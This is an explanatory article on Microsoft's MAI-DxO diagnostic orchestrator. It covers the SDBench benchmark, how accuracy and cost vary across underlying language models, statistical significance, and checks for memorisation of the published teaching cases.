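# How much Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO depends on general-purpose AI models

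## What is MAI-DxO, and which parts of it are Microsoft's own?

MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a research system that diagnoses difficult medical cases by making a language model act as a panel of doctors. It starts from two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then names a disease. Microsoft presented it on 30 June 2025. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it had solved up to 85% of a set of teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while a group of practising physicians had averaged 20%. Technical details appeared at the same time in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025).

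The journal Science published a larger version of the study on 22 October 2026. It used newer models, let some of the physicians look things up, and added 325 emergency-department admissions from the MIMIC-IV-ED hospital database. On the hard teaching cases, MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) the same day. The company uses "medical superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms the best human-led health care in medical reasoning and coordination.

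The reasoning in these headline results came from general-purpose OpenAI models, o3 in 2025 and GPT-5 in 2026, which Microsoft did not train. Antipov (2026) pointed out in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* that GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the hard cases without MAI-DxO and 83.2% with it, so the language model accounts for much of the lead over physicians. Anyone who wants to treat MAI-DxO as a medical product with medical limits therefore has to distinguish what Microsoft added from what the language model could already do.

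A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Its weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that encode its knowledge and abilities. A prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to work from. Microsoft's part of MAI-DxO consists of prompts and ordinary software that controls when the model is called again and what input it receives. This kind of work is called orchestration, and it does not change the model's weights.

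### The test

Most tests of medical AI are multiple-choice and include the whole case from the start. Models now score close to full marks on them. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, objected to this format in an interview carried by The Express Tribune, saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

Microsoft's alternative is SDBench, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, in which a doctor or an AI has to ask for each finding. Nori and colleagues built it from 304 consecutive cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), teaching sessions in which a doctor reasons aloud about a puzzling patient before the diagnosis is revealed. Some of the diagnoses are as ordinary as Covid-19 pneumonia, while another is low blood sugar in a newborn, caused by a hormone-producing tumour.

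The examinee starts each run with only a short abstract. One abstract describes a 52-year-old man who comes to a hospital in Argentina with fever and failing lungs. Imaging shows cloudy patches in his lungs, and red cells make up 56.9% of his blood by volume. From there, the examinee can ask questions about the patient's history or physical examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis. It must order tests by name, so a request for a "CBC" (complete blood count) is accepted but a request for "blood work" is not. It can give only one diagnosis, which ends the run.

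The requests go to the Gatekeeper, a second language model that has the full case file, including the final diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules. It releases findings, including scans, only when the examinee requests them, refuses vague requests, and does not interpret results or offer hints. It releases a finding that would by itself prove the disease only when the examinee orders the exact confirmatory test.

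Many requests are for information the journal never published. In early trials the Gatekeeper answered these with "Not Available", so the examinee could tell which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed. This answer also penalised sensible reasoning that took a different route. Nori and colleagues therefore changed the rule, and the Gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case, without indicating that it is invented. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, for anything that revealed the diagnosis. They flagged eight as possible problems and, after discussing them, concluded that none had done so.

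Once the examinee gives its final diagnosis, a third model, the Judge, scores it from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis. A 5 means the answer names the same disease or a more specific form of it. A 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong, and treatment would stay much the same. A 3 means the general category is right, but a serious error, such as the wrong cause or site, would change the work-up or the outlook. A 2 means the answer shares only superficial features with the published diagnosis, and a 1 means it shares nothing important. The benchmark counts scores of 4 and 5 as correct, and "accuracy" in all of Microsoft's 2025 figures means the share of cases with those scores.

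In-house physicians checked the Judge by grading 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 human ones themselves. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones, which is good by the usual standards. The physicians and the Judge disagreed on five cases in all, and in four of them the physicians thought the Judge was too strict.

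The benchmark also adds up what the examinee spends. Each physician visit costs a flat $300 and covers all questions and examination findings until the examinee orders a test. A language model translates each test order into standard American billing codes, and the software looks up those codes in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This works for more than 98% of orders, and a model estimates the price of the rest. Nori and colleagues present the totals as rough approximations, used mainly to stop an examinee from improving its accuracy by ordering every test.

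Microsoft needed capable general-purpose models to build this test as well as to run MAI-DxO. In the 2025 preprint, the Gatekeeper was o4-mini and the Judge was o3, both from OpenAI. When MAI-DxO ran on o3, the same model was therefore also grading its answers. This would be a serious concern if the grading were generous. The physicians' check suggests it was not, though 56 machine answers is a small sample.

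Microsoft also ran every model on the test without MAI-DxO, using the preprint's "baseline prompt". In a few lines, this prompt describes the model as a diagnostic assistant, gives the format for questions, test orders and diagnoses, and instructs the model to gather enough information to reach an answer. It assigns no roles and does not mention money. All the comparisons between MAI-DxO and "the model alone" use this basic prompt for the model alone, and a more careful single prompt might have produced better results.

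### Doctors on the same test

For the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper, had no time limit, and did not learn whether their answers were right. On average, each finished 36 cases, spending just under 12 minutes and ordering about seven tests per case. Their mean accuracy was 19.9%, and the best physician reached 41%. GPT-4o, an older general model working from the baseline prompt, scored higher than the best physician.

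The comparison has several weaknesses, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, which Microsoft had held back while it developed the system, whereas the models' headline figures cover all 304. This mismatch matters less than it may seem, because MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on the same 56 cases, and the AI systems generally did slightly better on them than on the full set. Most of those 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization of the published answers cannot explain much of the result.

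The ban on outside help matters more. The physicians could not use search engines, reference sites or AI tools, because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The rule was defensible for an experiment, but doctors don't work that way. Antipov reports that in the Science version, physicians scored 22.3% without reference material and 36.1% with it, a difference of about 14 percentage points, while MAI-DxO with GPT-5 scored 83.2%. Microsoft's 2025 claim that MAI-DxO was "four times" as accurate as physicians became "more than twice" as accurate.

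The doctors were all generalists or emergency physicians, and all worked alone. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer sends the patient to an oncologist, and the journal's cases often needed several specialists. The 2026 comparison also included no specialists, as *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, points out. Nori and colleagues concede that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases, and they leave open whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team. The doctors' score of 20% is little evidence of how good they are at their jobs, because the editors picked the cases for being baffling.

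On the emergency cases, which nobody had selected to stump the reader, the physicians scored 46.8% and MAI-DxO scored 80.3%. The gap is narrower than on the CPC cases but is still 33.5 points, so the difficulty of those teaching cases cannot fully explain MAI-DxO's lead.

Neither version shows how the system behaves with a healthy person. Every CPC case involves a disease, so a system that always found one would not be penalized. The input is also clean text, with no patient to examine and no rambling or half-remembered answers. Microsoft's next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where people will use MAI-DxO alongside their usual care. Specialists will then compare its conclusions with those the doctors reached independently.

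### One model, five doctors

Press accounts speak of several AI agents conferring, and King and Nori themselves wrote of orchestrating multiple language models. The set-up in the preprint is plainer. A single language model plays all five members of the panel, each of which has a name and a job:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases, with a probability for each, and revises it after every new finding.
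- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests a round, preferring those that best separate the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger plays devil's advocate, pointing out evidence that does not fit and proposing tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for a cheaper test that would tell the panel the same thing, and vetoes expensive ones that would tell it little.
- Dr. Checklist works silently, making sure that test names are valid and that the panel has not contradicted itself.

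Dr. Hypothesis is meant to update the probability of each candidate disease using Bayes' rule. A disease's probability after a finding is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how often the disease produces that finding. A finding that is common in one candidate disease and rare in the others should therefore move that disease up the list.

After this exchange, which Nori and colleagues call a "Chain of Debate", the panel chooses one of the three actions that SDBench permits. In each turn it may ask up to five questions, order up to three tests, or give a diagnosis, but only if its certainty has passed a set threshold. If it asks questions or orders tests, the Gatekeeper replies and the cycle starts again.

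The preprint includes a transcript of one case in which the panel's debate is brief. The journal published the case on 26 June 2025, and Microsoft ran it through MAI-DxO the same day. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and scans had shown thickened tissue around her heart, her large vessels and the back of her abdomen. MAI-DxO spent its first three turns asking questions, five at a time, on topics such as medicines, travel, family history and earlier scans. It then produced a message a few lines long, with roughly a sentence for each speaking role. The message listed three leading candidates: IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that scars organs), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare overgrowth of certain immune cells) and lymphoma. The panel proposed a blood test for IgG4. Dr. Test-Chooser's line added some cheap routine tests, Dr. Challenger's said that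 bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester but that the blood test was quicker, and Dr. Stewardship's approved the order.

The IgG4 level came back normal. In the next message, the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a particular mutation. It had already written down which staining pattern in the biopsy would prove the disease, and the biopsy showed that pattern.

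The transcript's labels, which the examinee never sees, mark both the IgG4 level and the biopsy report as synthetic, meaning that the Gatekeeper wrote them with the final diagnosis in front of it. A model that knows the answer may well write a more textbook-like result than a real laboratory would return. This isn't a leak, since a patient with the disease would presumably have had a similar biopsy result, and the physicians' review of 508 answers looked only for improper clues, not for results that were too typical. Human examinees also received invented findings, so the problem affects the comparison between them and the machine less than it affects the absolute scores.

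MAI-DxO comes in five variants. The instant-answer variant diagnoses from the opening abstract alone. The questions-only variant can question the patient but can't order tests, so it always costs $300, the price of a single visit. In the budgeted variant, a separate call to a language model tracks total spending against a limit, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing what they cost. The unconstrained variant runs the full panel without tracking costs. The ensemble variant runs several unconstrained panels independently, then uses another panel to choose among their diagnoses. Its cost includes the tests ordered by all the panels, accounting for duplicates. The ensemble running on o3 achieved the 85.5% score that Microsoft announced in 2025, while a single unconstrained panel on the same model scored 81.9%.

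Microsoft developed the design mainly on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, and then ran the same structure on models from other companies. Neither step changed any model's weights. King and Nori wrote that the orchestrator "turns any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians", and that it sits above the models it uses. The preprint makes the slightly narrower claim that MAI-DxO improves all models that are capable enough to begin with.

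### The hand-sanitizer case

One case in the preprint makes the division of labour easier to see. The patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had swallowed hand sanitizer there, which poisoned him. (The preprint does not give the patient's sex; "him" is for convenience.)

With the baseline prompt, o3 settled early on an antibiotic as the cause. It ordered a brain MRI, an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) and other tests. Its final diagnosis was wrong, and the bill was $3,431.

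MAI-DxO took a different approach from the first round onward. Dr. Hypothesis said the timing of the symptoms was a reason to consider toxins the patient might have been exposed to in the hospital. Before ordering any tests, the panel asked about hand sanitizer, and the Gatekeeper, answering for the patient, confirmed that the patient had drunk some. Tests for toxic alcohols then showed raised acetone, which the body produces when it breaks down the alcohol in some sanitizers. MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795, less than a quarter of the other bill.

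In the 2025 results, Microsoft used o3 for every MAI-DxO configuration it compared with o3 alone, so both runs had the same weights and the same knowledge of sanitizer, withdrawal and acetone. None of these topics appears in the five role descriptions. Microsoft's roles made OpenAI's model write down competing explanations before it spent money, and one of the explanations the model produced was correct.

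It is unclear how typical this case is. Nori and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and some of the contrast could be luck, because a language model can give different answers to the same case on different runs. They also read through a variety of cases in which the two set-ups disagreed. They report that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against the diagnosis it favoured and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to stay with its first impression and order tests that were reasonable but not the most informative. The sanitizer case fits that pattern, but a reading of selected transcripts cannot show the size of the effect.

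### Who supplies what

The same sorting works for the rest of the system. The table follows the design that Nori and colleagues describe.

| Part of MAI-DxO | Written by Microsoft | Supplied by the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| The panel | Five roles, their duties and the form of the debate | Everything the five "doctors" write |
| List of suspected diseases | The demand for three ranked candidates with probabilities | The diseases, the probabilities and their revision |
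| Questions and tests | The limits of five questions and three tests a turn | Which ones to ask for, and what the results mean |
| Decision to stop | The threshold of certainty | The estimate of certainty |
| Cost control | The Stewardship role, the ceiling and the option to cancel | The judgement that a cheaper test will do; a separate model call tracks the spending |
| Ensemble | Parallel panels and a final selection step | Each panel's diagnosis and the final choice |

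Physicians helped design the entries in the middle column, which draw on clinical experience. Junior doctors learn to list alternatives and distrust their first idea for the same reasons. But the middle column contains hardly any facts about diseases. The pathology, the pharmacology and the odds that a given rash means a given infection are all in the right column.

Researchers have built programs for sequential diagnosis since the 1960s, in fields including kidney disease, tissue pathology and trauma, and some reached expert level within their fields. Their builders had to enter the medical knowledge by hand, as tables of how strongly each finding was linked to each disease, using numbers supplied by experts. Nori and colleagues name that labour as a main reason why the approach never spread. Each program was confined to its field because it contained no other knowledge. MAI-DxO avoids this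 manual work by using a general-purpose model that has already learned the medicine, along with everything else its developer trained it on.

SDBench also combines Microsoft's own work with general-purpose models. The journal supplied the cases, and Microsoft and its physicians wrote the disclosure rules, the marking scale and the pricing method. General-purpose models read the cases, invent findings that the cases don't include, and mark the diagnoses.

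Microsoft trains its own language models, including MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI describes as built for complex problems. However, the models Microsoft tested on SDBench in 2025 all came from other developers. For the Science version, 凤凰网 names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek as suppliers and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

Microsoft presents this as a strength. Nori and colleagues argue that a hospital that adopts a model-agnostic system does not depend on a single supplier and need not keep up with each new release. This is fair for the middle column, since the roles and limits stay the same when someone swaps o3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the swap replaces everything in the right-hand column.

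## How did its accuracy change with the underlying model?

Microsoft has tested MAI-DxO on the 304 CPC cases with many different underlying models, keeping the system's roles and rules the same. Its 2025 study covered 15 models, and its 2026 study added newer ones. Together, the studies give a fair picture of how much MAI-DxO's accuracy changes with the model.

### Fifteen models in 2025

Nori and colleagues used 15 general-purpose models from six families. Seven came from OpenAI: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. (Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer.) The others were Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

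The models first worked through the cases under the baseline prompt. They could ask several questions or order several tests in one turn, but not both. For comparison, Microsoft then ran the models in the unconstrained variant of MAI-DxO.

With the baseline prompt, models that ordered few tests solved roughly 30% to 50% of the 304 cases, while those that ordered many solved 70% to 79%. GPT-4o solved 49.3% (150 cases). Of the 15 models, o3 did best, solving 78.6% (239 cases). Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than either Claude model.

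Nori and colleagues think the low-scoring models failed because they considered too few diseases. A model that doesn't consider a rare tumour won't order the scan that would reveal it, so it finishes early with the wrong answer. The stronger models seemed better at recognising complicated cases, and they ordered more tests to confirm or rule out possible diagnoses. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across models between accuracy and the amount of testing. A model with more medical knowledge might score higher and order more tests without the extra tests causing the higher score.

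MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the different providers' models, or about 33 more cases out of 304. The models with the lowest baseline scores gained most. With o3, a single unconstrained panel scored 81.9%, ten more cases than o3 alone. A panel with a spending limit scored 79.9%, and the ensemble of several panels scored 85.5%, 21 more cases than o3 alone. The preprint shows the individual gains for the Claude, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek models only as bars in a chart, so the average is the most exact figure available for them.

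The preprint claims an improvement for all "sufficiently capable" models but doesn't define a threshold for capability. Weak models gain more than strong ones, but a model can presumably be too weak to gain anything, because the five roles can only help a model that can keep them apart and remember a long case.

Microsoft developed MAI-DxO mainly on GPT-4.1, so the gains on other companies' models are good evidence that its roles and rules do not depend on the peculiarities of one model. The gains are weaker evidence about the size of the benefit, because Microsoft spent months refining MAI-DxO with physicians' help and compared it with a deliberately short prompt.

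### Could the gains be luck?

A gain of ten cases out of 304 could be chance, so Nori and colleagues used a one-sided paired permutation test with 10,000 resamples to check which gains were unlikely to be due to chance.

"Paired" means that the test compares the two set-ups case by case. Cases that both set-ups solved, or that both missed, don't help to distinguish them. If b is the number of cases that only MAI-DxO solved and c is the number that only the baseline prompt solved, the gain in accuracy is (b − c)/304. If MAI-DxO made no difference, either set-up would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these b + c cases. The software therefore decides at random, for each case, whether to swap the two results, then recalculates the gain. It repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the gain is at least as large as the real one, so a small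 p-value means that chance would rarely produce such a gain. Because the test is one-sided, it can detect only improvement, not whether MAI-DxO made a model worse.

With o3, a single MAI-DxO panel correctly diagnosed 10 more cases than the baseline prompt. How strongly this suggests that the panel helped depends on how many cases only one of them got right. If there were 50 such cases, split 30 to 20, chance alone would give MAI-DxO a lead at least that large about 10% of the time, which is too often to be confident that the panel helped. The ensemble's lead over the baseline was 21 cases. If the split was 36 to 15, chance would produce a lead at least that large only about 0.2% of the time.

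The accuracy gains from a single panel were significant, with p-values below 0.005, for every model except o3 and o4-mini. This threshold is strict enough to account for the number of comparisons. If MAI-DxO had no effect on accuracy for any of 15 models, the chance that even one would pass would be about 7%. The effect on accuracy for o3 and o4-mini is uncertain, because a real improvement of three points would be hard to detect with 304 cases. Both models did order significantly cheaper tests.

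The o3 ensemble's gain was also significant at p < 0.005, but the comparison was less even because the ensemble gets several attempts at each case and chooses among its answers, while the baseline gets one. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 21 extra cases may come from repetition alone. A fairer control would let o3 attempt each case several times under the baseline prompt and pick its best answer.

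### The 2026 results

The Science study repeated the comparison with GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and other models, again using the unconstrained variant. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives results for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already among the 15 models of 2025. The table adds the 2025 results for o3 and the more exact figure Antipov reported for GPT-5 with MAI-DxO. The last column shows the net fall in wrong diagnoses as a share of the errors under the baseline prompt.

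| Underlying model | Year of study | Baseline prompt | With MAI-DxO | Gain in percentage points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2026 | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 | about two-fifths |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 | about half |
| o3 | 2025 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 | 20% |

In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO's roles and rules stayed the same, but its score varied by about 18 points depending on the model, from almost 69% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to almost 87% with GPT-5.5. The orchestration narrowed the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 32.5 points behind GPT-5 under the baseline prompt, which was a few lines of instructions, and about 14 points behind inside MAI-DxO. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash inside MAI-DxO solved fewer cases than GPT-5 did with the baseline prompt.

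GPT-5 solved one more case than o3 under the baseline prompt and four more inside MAI-DxO. These differences are too small to rank the two models, especially since the results come from two studies. The score also depends on the Gatekeeper and the Judge. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the benchmark's public web page, that the tester's chosen configuration fixes both, and a stricter Judge or a Gatekeeper that reveals more would shift every result.

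### Why weaker models usually gain more

The pattern is partly arithmetic, because GPT-5 starts at 78.9% and could gain at most 21.1 points, which is less than Gemini 2.5 Flash gained. Microsoft's researchers gave TechCrunch a similar explanation. According to Сизов, they said that accuracy gains naturally shrink as a model approaches the theoretical maximum.

The practical maximum is probably below 100%, because the physicians who checked the Judge thought it had wrongly failed some correct answers, and a written file may not always contain enough information to settle a diagnosis. But the maximum must be higher than 83%, because GPT-5.5 reached almost 87% on the CPC cases and the o3 ensemble reached 85.5%. GPT-5 therefore did not improve inside MAI-DxO even though there was room for a higher score.

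GPT-5 and o3 also gained less than Gemini 2.5 Flash when measured by the share of errors removed, which adjusts for their different starting accuracies. One likely reason is that the cases a strong model gets wrong are the hardest in the set. If a model does not connect a patient's findings with the right disease, asking it to rank three candidates will not put that disease on the list. A weaker model's errors probably include more cases that it had the knowledge to solve but handled badly.

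The way the gain is calculated also exaggerates the pattern slightly. The gain is the MAI-DxO score minus the baseline score, so an unlucky baseline run both lowers a model's starting score and inflates its apparent improvement. A score of around 75% on 304 cases has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Chance variation of that size could reorder models with similar gains, but it cannot explain the difference of about 18 points between the gains of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

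### The authors' explanations

Nori and colleagues suggest that MAI-DxO helps weak and strong models in different ways. A weak model struggles to organise the work of diagnosis. MAI-DxO gives it a structure by making it keep an explicit list of diseases and choose tests that distinguish between them. This should prevent premature closure (ending the search as soon as a plausible diagnosis turns up) and make the model less likely to overlook a rare disease.

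For strong models, which can already organise the work, "Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" puts more weight on the problem of anchoring, which means holding on to a first impression despite later evidence against it. The panel's written list keeps the alternatives in view, and Dr. Challenger looks for findings that do not fit the leading diagnosis.

An example from the Science study shows GPT-5 anchoring. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026), a column on the Chinese site DoNews, describes a simulated case built from a past patient's record. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5 focused on nerve damage and problems with the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as blood pressure. It ordered one test after another along those lines and concluded that several factors together were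 to blame.

With MAI-DxO, the same model put together a different set of facts. The patient had had gastric bypass surgery, which can reduce nutrient absorption, and ate little fruit. Together with the gum and tooth problems, this suggested scurvy, a disease caused by lack of vitamin C. The panel ordered a blood test for the vitamin, which confirmed the diagnosis.

Nerve damage could explain weak legs and repeated falls, but not bleeding gums. A panel member assigned to point out unexplained findings should help here, and GPT-5 clearly had enough knowledge of scurvy to recognise it. In a review of selected cases, the researchers found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes followed a mistaken first judgement in this way, as 字母榜 also reports.

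The third explanation in the preprint concerns post-training, in which developers take a model already trained on a huge quantity of text and train it further to behave as a useful general assistant. Nori and colleagues hypothesise that this stage leaves models with habits suited to general use, which take over when the prompt is short. MAI-DxO's detailed instructions may override them. The researchers do not say which habits they mean, but a model trained to give helpful answers promptly might tend to settle on a diagnosis too soon.

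The preprint does not test these explanations by experiment. The evidence for anchoring comes from transcripts of cases in which MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed. These help show how individual mistakes happened, but the people reading them knew which system produced each one and what each role was meant to do. The explanations based on scaffolding for weak models and on post-training habits are interpretations of the overall scores.

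The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because MAI-DxO adds the ranked list, the devil's advocate, the rules on tests, the threshold for stopping and a lot of extra text to the baseline prompt all at once. To find out whether Dr. Challenger reduces anchoring, someone would have to run the panel without that role and count how often it failed to revise its diagnosis. To test the ranked list, they could add only that requirement to the baseline prompt. If most of the gain appeared, the other four roles would contribute little to it.

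Nori and colleagues did properly test one feature, the batching of requests. MAI-DxO normally sends its requests in batches, whereas the human doctors made theirs one by one. The researchers ran the o3 panel both ways on the 56 most recent cases. Its accuracy was 83.9% each time, so batching made no difference to accuracy, at least with o3.

### The GPT-5.5 exception

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, well after GPT-5. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the CPC cases against GPT-5's 78.9%, solving about 21 fewer. Inside MAI-DxO, GPT-5.5 gained about 15 percentage points and finished ahead of GPT-5. Although it was newer and generally stronger, it responded to orchestration more like the weak models of 2025.

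Bad luck in the baseline run could explain GPT-5.5's low score and some of its large gain with MAI-DxO. If the baseline scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 are treated as two independent samples of 304 cases, they differ by about two standard errors, a gap that chance would produce around one time in 20. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole gain, which is more than four standard errors on the same rough calculation.

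Missing medical knowledge doesn't explain the lower score either, because the two GPT-5.5 runs used the same weights. The model already had what it needed to reach almost 87% when it scored 72%, but the short prompt didn't bring it out. The post-training hypothesis predicts this result if OpenAI's later training gave GPT-5.5 habits that suit most users but work badly on long diagnostic puzzles. Nori and colleagues proposed the hypothesis before GPT-5.5 existed, which counts slightly in its favour, but nobody has shown what the habits are.

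The weakest models in 2025 seemed to fail by ordering too few tests, but GPT-5.5 spent slightly more per case without MAI-DxO than with it, so it may have ordered the wrong tests or misread the results. Its trouble without the panel seems to be confined to the harder, stranger cases, since Сизов reports that it scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without the panel. If it could not cope with the format of the baseline prompt, it would presumably have done badly on the emergency cases too.

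An outside group could investigate this fairly easily, though the journal's cases require a licence. Nori and colleagues have published code that runs the baseline agent with GPT-5 by default, and users can substitute another model or agent. Running GPT-5.5 several times under the original prompt would show how much of its low score was due to chance. Running it with a longer single prompt that asked for alternative diagnoses and contrary evidence would show whether better instructions alone could replace the five-doctor panel.

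The exception matters when choosing an underlying model, because GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 at baseline but lower inside MAI-DxO. The gap inside MAI-DxO was about four points, or 11 cases, which could be due to chance. But GPT-5.5's own score rose by much more than that between the two tests, which means that a model's result under one short prompt is only a minimum for what it can do. A hospital would need to test each candidate inside the system it intended to use.

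### Had the models seen the cases before?

These scores would be less impressive if the models had learned the published answers during training. The journal keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them anyway. MAI-DxO's designers could also have unintentionally overfitted its roles and rules to the cases used in development.

Microsoft guarded against both problems by dividing the cases by date. It developed MAI-DxO with the 248 older cases and kept the 56 most recent, published in 2024 and 2025, hidden until it had settled its methods. Most of the 56 were published after the tested models' training data ended. If MAI-DxO's results came from remembered answers or overfitting, it should have done noticeably worse on these newer cases.

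MAI-DxO did about as well on the recent cases as on the older ones. The o3 panel solved 47 of the 56 recent cases (83.9%) and 249 of the full set of 304 (81.9%). If the same variant produced both figures, it solved 202 of the 248 older cases (81.5%). MAI-DxO also kept its advantage over the baseline prompt on the recent cases.

The check is reassuring but imprecise, because 56 cases is a small sample. The difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. The check would probably have detected memorisation that added ten points to the score on the older cases, but it could have missed an effect of four or five points. The recent cases might also have been a little easier, which would hide such an effect. A caption in the preprint overstates the evidence by describing the recent cases as "provably outside the training corpora", since the main text claims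 this only for the majority.

The headline scores include the older cases, which the designers could consult. In the 2025 study, these made up 248 of the 304 cases behind each full-set percentage, or about four in five. Nori and colleagues have since divided the released data into training, validation and test sets, and they say that published results combine the validation and test sets. The o3 panel scored similarly on old and new cases, so including the older ones probably makes little difference to the 2025 figures.

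Memorisation is harder to rule out for the 2026 results. The Science results again cover 304 of the journal's cases, as 字母榜 reports. GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, so its training data may include cases from 2024 that were outside o3's, and the 2025 check doesn't apply to the newer model. GPT-5.5's low baseline score is some evidence against memorisation, since a model that remembered the published answers should have done well under any prompt. But the model might recall a half-remembered case more readily when the panel has to write down three candidate diseases. Testing it on cases published after its training data ended would give clearer evidence.

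## What does orchestration add when the model is already strong?

When the underlying model is strong, MAI-DxO's clearest effect on the CPC cases is to lower the cost. Running GPT-5 in the unconstrained panel raised its accuracy by only about four percentage points but cut its cost per case by about $3,000, from roughly $8,400 to $5,431.

These sums are the estimated price of the tests and physician visits that the examinee asked for. Сизов mistakenly describes them as the cost of running the AI. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running o3 at about 15 cents a case in 2025 and treated it as negligible.

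### The accuracy-cost frontier

Microsoft plots the accuracy of each examinee, human or machine, against its average cost per case. One result dominates another if it is at least as accurate and costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two measures. The results that no other result dominates form the accuracy-cost frontier, also known as a Pareto frontier, along which greater accuracy always costs more.

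The table gives the main results on the CPC cases. The physicians in the 2025 study saw only the 56 most recent cases.

| Study | Examinee | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, baseline prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| 2025 | o3, baseline prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
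| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5, baseline prompt | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, cheapest of three settings | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, middle setting | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5, most accurate setting | 83.2% | $5,431 |

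All three o3 panels dominate o3 alone on accuracy and cost, and all three GPT-5 settings dominate GPT-5 alone. The cheapest GPT-5 setting cut costs by about 84% compared with GPT-5 using the baseline prompt, but it solved only two more cases, which is no real difference.

Whether MAI-DxO costs less than physicians depends on the setting, and no setting Microsoft tested had both the highest accuracy and the lowest cost. The 20% saving reported in the preprint's abstract applies to the budgeted panel. The unconstrained panel cost 60% more than the physicians, and the ensemble, which produced the headline 85.5% accuracy, cost more than twice as much as the physicians. In the Science study, the most accurate setting cost $706 more per case than physicians with references, while the two cheaper settings were both more accurate and less expensive than those physicians.

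박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-DxO cuts estimated costs to a half or a third of those of existing systems. MAI-DxO's three settings cost roughly two-thirds, a quarter and a sixth as much as GPT-5 alone. The claim fits better when the comparison is with physicians, since MAI-DxO's costs of $2,241 and $1,303 are 47% and 28% of theirs.

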